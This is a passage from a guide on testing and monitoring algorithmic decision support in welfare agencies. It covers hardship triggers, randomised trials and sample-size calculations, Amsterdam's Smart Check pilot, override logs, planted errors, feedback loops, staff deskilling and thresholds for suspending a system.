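If people aren't penalized for a first mistake, some will take less care, and a few will present fraud as a mistake. Forgiving only first mistakes and keeping penalties for proven deceit reduces that risk. Removing the chance of error is often better still. In Estonia, parents of a newborn don't have to apply for benefits, because the state proposes the ones they qualify for and they only confirm. This design is considerate of parents without requiring a person or machine to feel empathy when the decision is made.

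### Cases that should go to a person

Software can apply forgiving rules, but it also needs rules for when to stop and let a person decide. The list of features that always send a file to staff should include signs of hardship, and the software should check for them before any refusal or debt takes effect. These signs might be a recent death or hospital stay, a debt larger than a month's income, a household with children that would be left without money, or a message from a claimant who seems desperate. Fixed rules can detect most of these, and a language model can search messages for the last.

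Suppose an agency issues 10,000 refusals a year and 300 of them would cause severe hardship. The triggers pick out 1,200 cases for review, including 240 of the 300. At half an hour each, the reviews take 600 hours, and one in five of the cases reviewed involves severe hardship. The triggers miss the other 60 people, so anyone should be able to ask for a caseworker, by telephone as well as online, and the refusal letter should explain how. The agency can also review a random sample of the remaining refusals to find out what kinds of hardship the triggers miss.

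### Checking that mercy reaches people evenly

Bloom's criticism applies to all these measures, since any power to be lenient can favour people whom officials find likeable. Counting how often officials say yes isn't enough to tell whether this is happening. In this invented example, two groups contain the same number of people in severe hardship.

| | Fluent in the official language | Not fluent |
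|---|---|---|
| People in severe hardship | 200 | 200 |
| Asked for leniency | 160 | 60 |
| Received it | 80 | 30 |
| Share of requests granted | 50% | 50% |
| Share of people in hardship helped | 40% | 15% |

Officials granted the same share of requests from both groups, but people in one group were far more likely to get help because more of them knew how to ask. The agency can address this by contacting people itself when a trigger applies. If the share of requests granted had differed, the agency would need to examine its officials' judgments instead. A second official could decide a sample of the same requests from a written summary of the facts, without the claimant's name or any record of their behavior at the hearing.

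The agency can estimate how many people are in hardship only by contacting a random sample of those it has refused, and the numbers in any one group may be too small to rule out chance. It should also track how much leniency it grants in total, because it could treat all groups equally by granting none.

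## Testing the combination before rollout and monitoring it in use

A supplier can usually show how often its model is right on old files. But claimants like Rosa Lind get decisions from caseworkers who have read the model's output, and those decisions may be no better than before. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a randomised trial in which the language model GPT-4 alone scored 92% on written medical cases. Physicians who could use it scored 76% and physicians without it 74%, a difference that chance could explain. Current models are much stronger than GPT-4, but testing the model alone still doesn't show what people do with its answers.

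Advice can also change decisions without improving them. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, in which the judge saw a recommendation from the Public Safety Assessment in randomly selected bail hearings. The judge's decisions matched the recommendation in 70% of cases when it was hidden and in about 75% when it was visible, but the share of wrong decisions stayed the same.

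### Staff alone, staff with the machine, and the machine alone

An agency needs to compare the results of staff alone, staff with the machine, and the machine alone on comparable cases. It can randomly choose which cases or caseworkers get the machine's advice. Where the law allows software to decide, the agency can send some cases to the machine alone. Elsewhere, it can run the machine silently on every live case and store the answers where decision-makers can't see them. The silent run should start some weeks before the randomized trial, to show whether live files resemble the supplier's test files before anyone's benefit depends on the machine's answers.

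Random assignment also eases the selective labels problem. Suppose each group has 1,000 applicants for benefit advances, and staff pay 800 of them. Of those paid, 720 repay when staff decide alone and 740 repay when staff use the machine. Nobody knows how many of the refused applicants would have repaid, but both groups should contain about the same number of people, *R*, who would repay if paid.

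wrong refusals by staff alone = *R* − 720

wrong refusals by staff with the machine = *R* − 740

Whatever *R* is, the advice prevented about 20 wrong refusals as well as 20 bad payments. Ben-Michael and colleagues show that this reasoning holds if the advice affects applicants only through the decision. That condition could fail if an official tells an applicant about the score. If the machine decides alone, the method gives only a range, because the machine might pay people whom staff would refuse.

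### Randomising cases or caseworkers

If the agency randomises which cases come with machine advice, each caseworker decides some cases with it and some without, so differences between strict and generous staff largely cancel out. But what caseworkers learn from the advice can affect how they decide the cases without it. They also get used to the advice more slowly than they would after a full rollout.

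In *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, Wang and Baiocchi (2026) reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with the effects of repeated use. They distinguish several such effects, which the invented figures below illustrate.

| Caseworkers in month six of a trial | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|
| Have never had the machine | 12% |
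| Get it this month for the first time | 8% |
| Have had it since month one | 9% |
| Had it since month one and lose it this month | 14% |

The machine at first cuts errors by 4 percentage points. As staff get used to it, they lose 1 point of that gain, perhaps because they check less, leaving a benefit of 3 points. Staff who lose the machine make more errors than colleagues who never had it, which suggests that their skill has declined. A trial that compared only the first and third rows would show the 3-point benefit but miss both the lost point and the apparent decline in skill.

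Wang and Baiocchi propose measuring all of these effects by giving some caseworkers the machine throughout the trial, giving others no access to it, and having the rest start or stop using it on staggered dates. This design needs many caseworkers and estimates the total benefit less precisely than a trial with one group that has the machine and one that doesn't. A small agency might do better with the two-group trial, ending with a short period in which no one uses the machine.

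The trial should also use the screen, caseload and override rules that the agency plans to keep. In *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, Raji and Liu (2025) argue that a judge's readiness to follow an algorithm depends partly on how researchers set up the experiment.

### Outcomes that show whether decisions improved

Because agreement with past decisions rewards the machine for repeating old mistakes, an agency should measure other outcomes:

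- Errors found by independent review. Reviewers decide a random sample of files afresh, without seeing the original decision, the machine's answer or which group the file came from.
- Harm, such as evictions or debts that the agency later cancels. Records from another body are best, like the hospital data in the Colorado child-protection trial.
- Differences in errors and harm between groups of claimants.
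- Staff time per case, including later corrections and appeals.
- Successful appeals, reported together with how many people appealed.

The agency should choose one main outcome before the trial, because every extra outcome it tests adds a chance of a false alarm.

### How many cases a trial needs

Suppose reviewers now find errors in 12% of decisions, and the agency would adopt the machine if that fell to 9%. It wants an 80% chance of detecting such a fall (80% power) with a test at the 5% level. The standard formula uses 1.96 for that level and 0.84 for that power:

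cases per group ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.12 × 0.88 + 0.09 × 0.91) / (0.12 − 0.09)² ≈ 1,630

This assumes that every case is independent. If the agency randomises caseworkers, 50 files from one caseworker carry less information than 50 files from 50 caseworkers, because a careless caseworker makes errors in many of them. The intraclass correlation measures this similarity as the share of all variation that lies between caseworkers. With 50 files each and a correlation of 0.02, the agency has to multiply the number of cases by

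1 + (50 − 1) × 0.02 = 1.98

It then needs about 3,230 cases, or 65 caseworkers, in each group. Reviewing both groups' cases at 40 minutes each would take about 4,300 hours. A smaller agency can only partly make up for having fewer caseworkers by giving each of them more cases. With 40 caseworkers per group, each would have to decide about 220 cases, and with fewer than 33, no number of cases would be enough. Such an agency could randomise cases instead, or run a joint trial with other agencies.

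Detecting differences between groups of claimants requires far larger trials. To detect the same fall among people who make up a tenth of all claimants, the agency would need about 350 caseworkers in each trial group, each handling 50 files. It can reduce that number by sending more of those people's files to the reviewers.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

In 2019 the city of Amsterdam began designing Smart Check, a model to screen welfare applications. Caseworkers were passing suspicious applications to investigators, who could demand bank records and visit homes. More than half of these investigations found nothing wrong. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that the city wanted fewer investigations, a larger share of them justified, and less bias.

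The developers trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. It used 15 facts, such as assets and earlier benefits, and left out gender, nationality and age. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* points to a weakness in the training data. More than half of the training cases were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of actual applicants. The city also admitted that its labels depended on subjective judgment.

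Before the live pilot, the city ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Staff reinvestigated those it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports published the results for the original model.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
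| Wrongly flagged, as a share of applicants who did not merit investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model's results were worse for non-Dutch applicants on the first three measures and for Dutch applicants on the last. The city chose to equalise the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. It also tested its own caseworkers, which few agencies do, and found that they wrongly flagged women and Dutch applicants more often.

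To correct the model, the developers changed how much each past case counted in training. Among people who had merited investigation, they gave more weight to those with Western nationalities and less to the others. They did the reverse among people who had not merited it. The model then wrongly flagged almost equal shares of Western and non-Western applicants. But the gap between full-time parents and other applicants widened, and the city had not tested for it. In *Researchworthiness*, an entry in the national Algorithm Register, the city stated that the model could judge better than a member of staff which applications to investigate.

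#### The live pilot

In the spring and summer of 2023, the city ran nearly 1,600 new applications through Smart Check. According to the joint investigation, the model flagged more people than caseworkers did and was no better at finding applications that merited investigation. The bias had also reversed. Women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch ones. Lighthouse Reports thinks the city set the threshold too low, which would explain the extra flags but not the reversed bias. Running the model silently on new applications could have revealed the extra flags before they affected anyone.

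The city's research platform, openresearch.amsterdam, reports instead that the model seemed to do better than the old method, with fewer wrong flags, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. The sources also disagree about whether the model was compared with staff. The joint investigation describes a person reviewing the same applications, while Lighthouse Reports writes that the model fully replaced the old screening, so no comparison was possible. According to the register, an employee checked the applications the model had flagged. That check could catch wrong flags, but it could not replace a group of applications that caseworkers screened without the model.

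The pilot was also small for measuring bias. Suppose it wrongly flagged 12.2% of 800 women and 10% of 800 men. The rate for women would be 22% higher, but chance could explain the difference.

#### The decision to stop

The Participation Council, which represented benefit recipients, had asked the city to end the project in March 2022. The council considered the use of personal data disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Hans de Zwart, an outside adviser, warned that equal results for migrants overall could hide unequal treatment of migrant women. Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible, stopped the pilot in November 2023 because the city could not rule out discrimination. The city estimated it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 on a consultant.

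Some officials disagreed with the alderman's decision. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted another 12 months of testing. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, pointed out that the city had gone back to a process with biases of its own. The decision was reasonable, because the city had made proof of fairness a condition and could not meet it. But after the pilot, the city still could not show which method treated applicants better. The city would have spent the money better if the pilot had included a randomised group screened only by caseworkers, and a plan to correct the caseworkers' bias if the model failed.

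### Reading override logs

Once a system is in use, a log can record the machine's advice, the final decision, the reason for any override and how long the caseworker had the file open. An override rate near zero may mean that the model is very good or that nobody is checking it. If the silent test found that the machine was wrong in 6% of cases and staff now override 1% of its recommendations, they must be accepting errors in at least 5% of cases, unless the machine has improved or the cases have become easier.

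A count of overrides can't separate good ones from bad ones, so the agency should also look at who overrides the model and in which cases. If one caseworker has no overrides in 400 files while colleagues override the model in 5% of similar files, chance can't explain the difference. If staff mostly override refusals for claimants from one group, either the model refuses that group too often or the staff favour it. Independent reviewers should therefore decide a sample of both overridden and accepted cases.

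### Planted errors

To test whether staff are paying attention, the agency can put closed files with known answers into the queue and attach wrong advice to some of them. If staff catch 45 of 60 planted errors, they probably catch between 64% and 86% of similar errors. The planted errors should resemble the machine's real ones, because anyone would notice an obvious error, such as a medical report about the wrong person.

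Staff should know that some files contain planted errors, and the software must stop any letters in those cases from going out. Five planted errors per caseworker are too few to judge individual performance. The agency should use the results to improve the screen, the training or the time allowed per case.

### Decisions without the machine

After rollout, an agency can't keep comparing assisted and unassisted decisions unless staff still decide some cases alone. With 20,000 cases a year, it could have the machine produce advice on every case but hide it from staff in a random 5%. Independent review of those 1,000 cases and 1,000 assisted ones would probably detect a difference between error rates of 12% and 8%. The agency shouldn't hide advice that prevents serious and immediate harm, such as a warning that a claimant may be suicidal.

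This comparison can mislead if staff have become worse at working alone. The assisted decisions then look better mainly because of that decline. To check for this, the agency can give caseworkers files from its original noise audit that they haven't seen, have them decide without advice, and compare the results with those from before the launch.

### Appeals

Appeals can reveal errors that reviewers miss, because the claimant may bring new facts. But appeals miss most wrong approvals and many wrong refusals, and a result can arrive after the agency has replaced the model. A fall in appeals could result from better decisions or from a more confusing refusal letter. The agency should store the model version and its advice with each case, so that it can trace a successful appeal to its cause. It should also contact a random sample of people who were refused but didn't appeal.

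### How staff absorb a machine's errors

A biased machine can change how people judge even before they see its advice. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) reports experiments with 1,401 participants. In one, 50 people briefly saw sets of 12 faces and judged whether each set looked more sad or more happy. They answered "more sad" 53% of the time, though the correct figure was 50%. An image-recognition model trained on their answers classified the faces as "more sad" 65% of the time.

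New participants judged each set, saw the model's answer and could then change their own. Before they had seen any of the model's answers, their first answers were "more sad" 49.9% of the time. Once they began seeing them, the figure averaged 56.3%, and it reached 61.4% in the last block. People who saw other people's answers instead showed no such change.

The model exaggerated the bias because the human answers were noisy. When the researchers trained it on accurate answers with a 3-point lean towards "more sad", it reproduced that lean, but when they trained it on random answers with the same lean, it output "more sad" every time.

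People can also learn to make more accurate judgments by working with a machine. In another experiment, participants estimated what percentage of the dots on a screen were moving to the right. Their own average error fell from 15.0 to 13.5 percentage points while they worked with an accurate algorithm. A biased algorithm influenced participants as much as the accurate one, but they thought it had influenced them less.

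These were short tasks with no consequences, and caseworkers also learn from colleagues, training and appeals. Nobody has shown the same drift in a benefit agency. But participants drifted even though they always gave their own answer first, so asking caseworkers for a provisional judgment may prevent anchoring on individual files without stopping the slower drift.

### Whether staff lose skill

The best-known sign of skill loss comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for growths in the bowel. After Polish clinics introduced AI assistance, the share of unassisted examinations in which experienced doctors found a precancerous growth fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarises the objections that the study had only 19 doctors, that the patients examined before and after differed, and that two related measures did not fall significantly.

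A newer Norwegian trial found no loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after AI use. Experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before the AI was introduced and 27.2% after it was removed, but the uncertainty range includes a fall to about 23%. The researchers planned for 688 examinations in each phase for each experience group, to detect a rise from 30% to 35%. The formula used above gives about 1,370 for that, so the trial could have missed a moderate loss.

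Experiments outside medicine have had mixed results. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Grace Liu and colleagues (2026) report randomised trials with 1,222 people on tasks such as mathematics and reading. AI help improved results at first, but people then did worse without it and gave up more often. Lira (2025) found that people who practised writing with AI improved more on a later test than people who practised without it. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) concludes that the experiments in which people did worse without AI do not establish a lasting loss of skill.

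The risk is serious enough for an agency to measure, but too uncertain to justify rejecting useful software. *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026) describes a trade-off in which giving work to people who are less accurate than the AI worsens results now but builds their skill through practice. The randomly selected cases that staff decide without AI advice provide some of that practice, though one file in 20 may not be enough.

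### Retraining on decisions the machine influenced

In the address example, staff wrongly refused 60% of eligible claimants with irregular histories, and the model trained on their decisions refused them all. If staff then see the model's advice and follow it in half of the cases they would have approved, refusals rise to 80%. The advice then matches 80% of recorded decisions instead of 60%, so the model looks more accurate even though every claimant is eligible. If staff also learn the pattern from the model and would refuse 70% without its advice, refusals rise to 85%. Each time the model is retrained on those records, the error looks better supported.

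Amnesty International describes this kind of feedback loop in the Dutch childcare benefits model, which learned from experience without meaningful human oversight and flagged non-Dutch nationals more often. A fraud model can create a similar loop if investigators check only the people it flags, because they then won't find fraud by anyone else.

An agency can avoid this by training on independently reviewed files, appeal results and outcomes from random checks. Decisions that staff made without the machine's advice are the next best source, but they still contain human bias, and staff may already have picked up some of the machine's biases. The agency should treat a retrained model as new and repeat its tests, including the paired-file test, before anyone uses it.

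### When to suspend the system

Before launch, when nobody yet has a reason to defend the system, the agency should decide how many errors would lead it to suspend use. Suppose it expects errors in 9% of assisted decisions and reviews 200 of them a month. It would expect about 18 errors a month and could suspend the system at 30. If the error rate stayed at 9%, chance would produce 30 or more errors in fewer than one month in a hundred, while a doubling of the rate would usually trigger a suspension within a month.

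A named official outside the project team should have the power to suspend the system, and enough caseworkers must be able to take over. If staff working without the system would do more harm, the agency can suspend it only for the affected type of case, or let it continue approving cases while staff decide the rest. The agency should also find and correct past decisions with the same fault and repay any money owed.

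| Warning sign | Likely causes | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no overrides | Very accurate model, or staff who don't check it | Plant errors and review accepted advice; suspend the advice if staff miss most serious errors |
| Sudden rise in overrides | Worse model, new law, different cases or lost trust | Review a sample within days; suspend if machine errors exceed the limit |
| Sudden rise in refusals, flags or debts | Wrong threshold, changed form or faulty data | Suspend adverse decisions at once and compare new inputs with the test files |
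| More errors or harm in one group | Biased labels or inputs, or uneven overrides | Suspend for the affected decisions unless review rules out unlawful discrimination; recheck past cases |
| Assisted staff no better than staff alone | Poor advice, bad screen design or fading attention | Withdraw the advice where it brings no gain in accuracy or time; suspend if it makes decisions worse |
| Staff do worse without the machine than before launch | Lost skill or absorbed errors | Schedule more unassisted work with feedback; build up the fallback team before any planned shutdown |
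| Fewer appeals but no fewer errors in review | Unclear letters, or people giving up | Rewrite the letters and contact a sample of refused claimants |
| Several successful appeals with the same cause | A wrong rule or a repeated model error | Suspend that type of decision and reopen every affected case |
| A legal ruling or advice that the method is unlawful | A rule that doesn't match the statute | Suspend immediately, whatever the accuracy figures |
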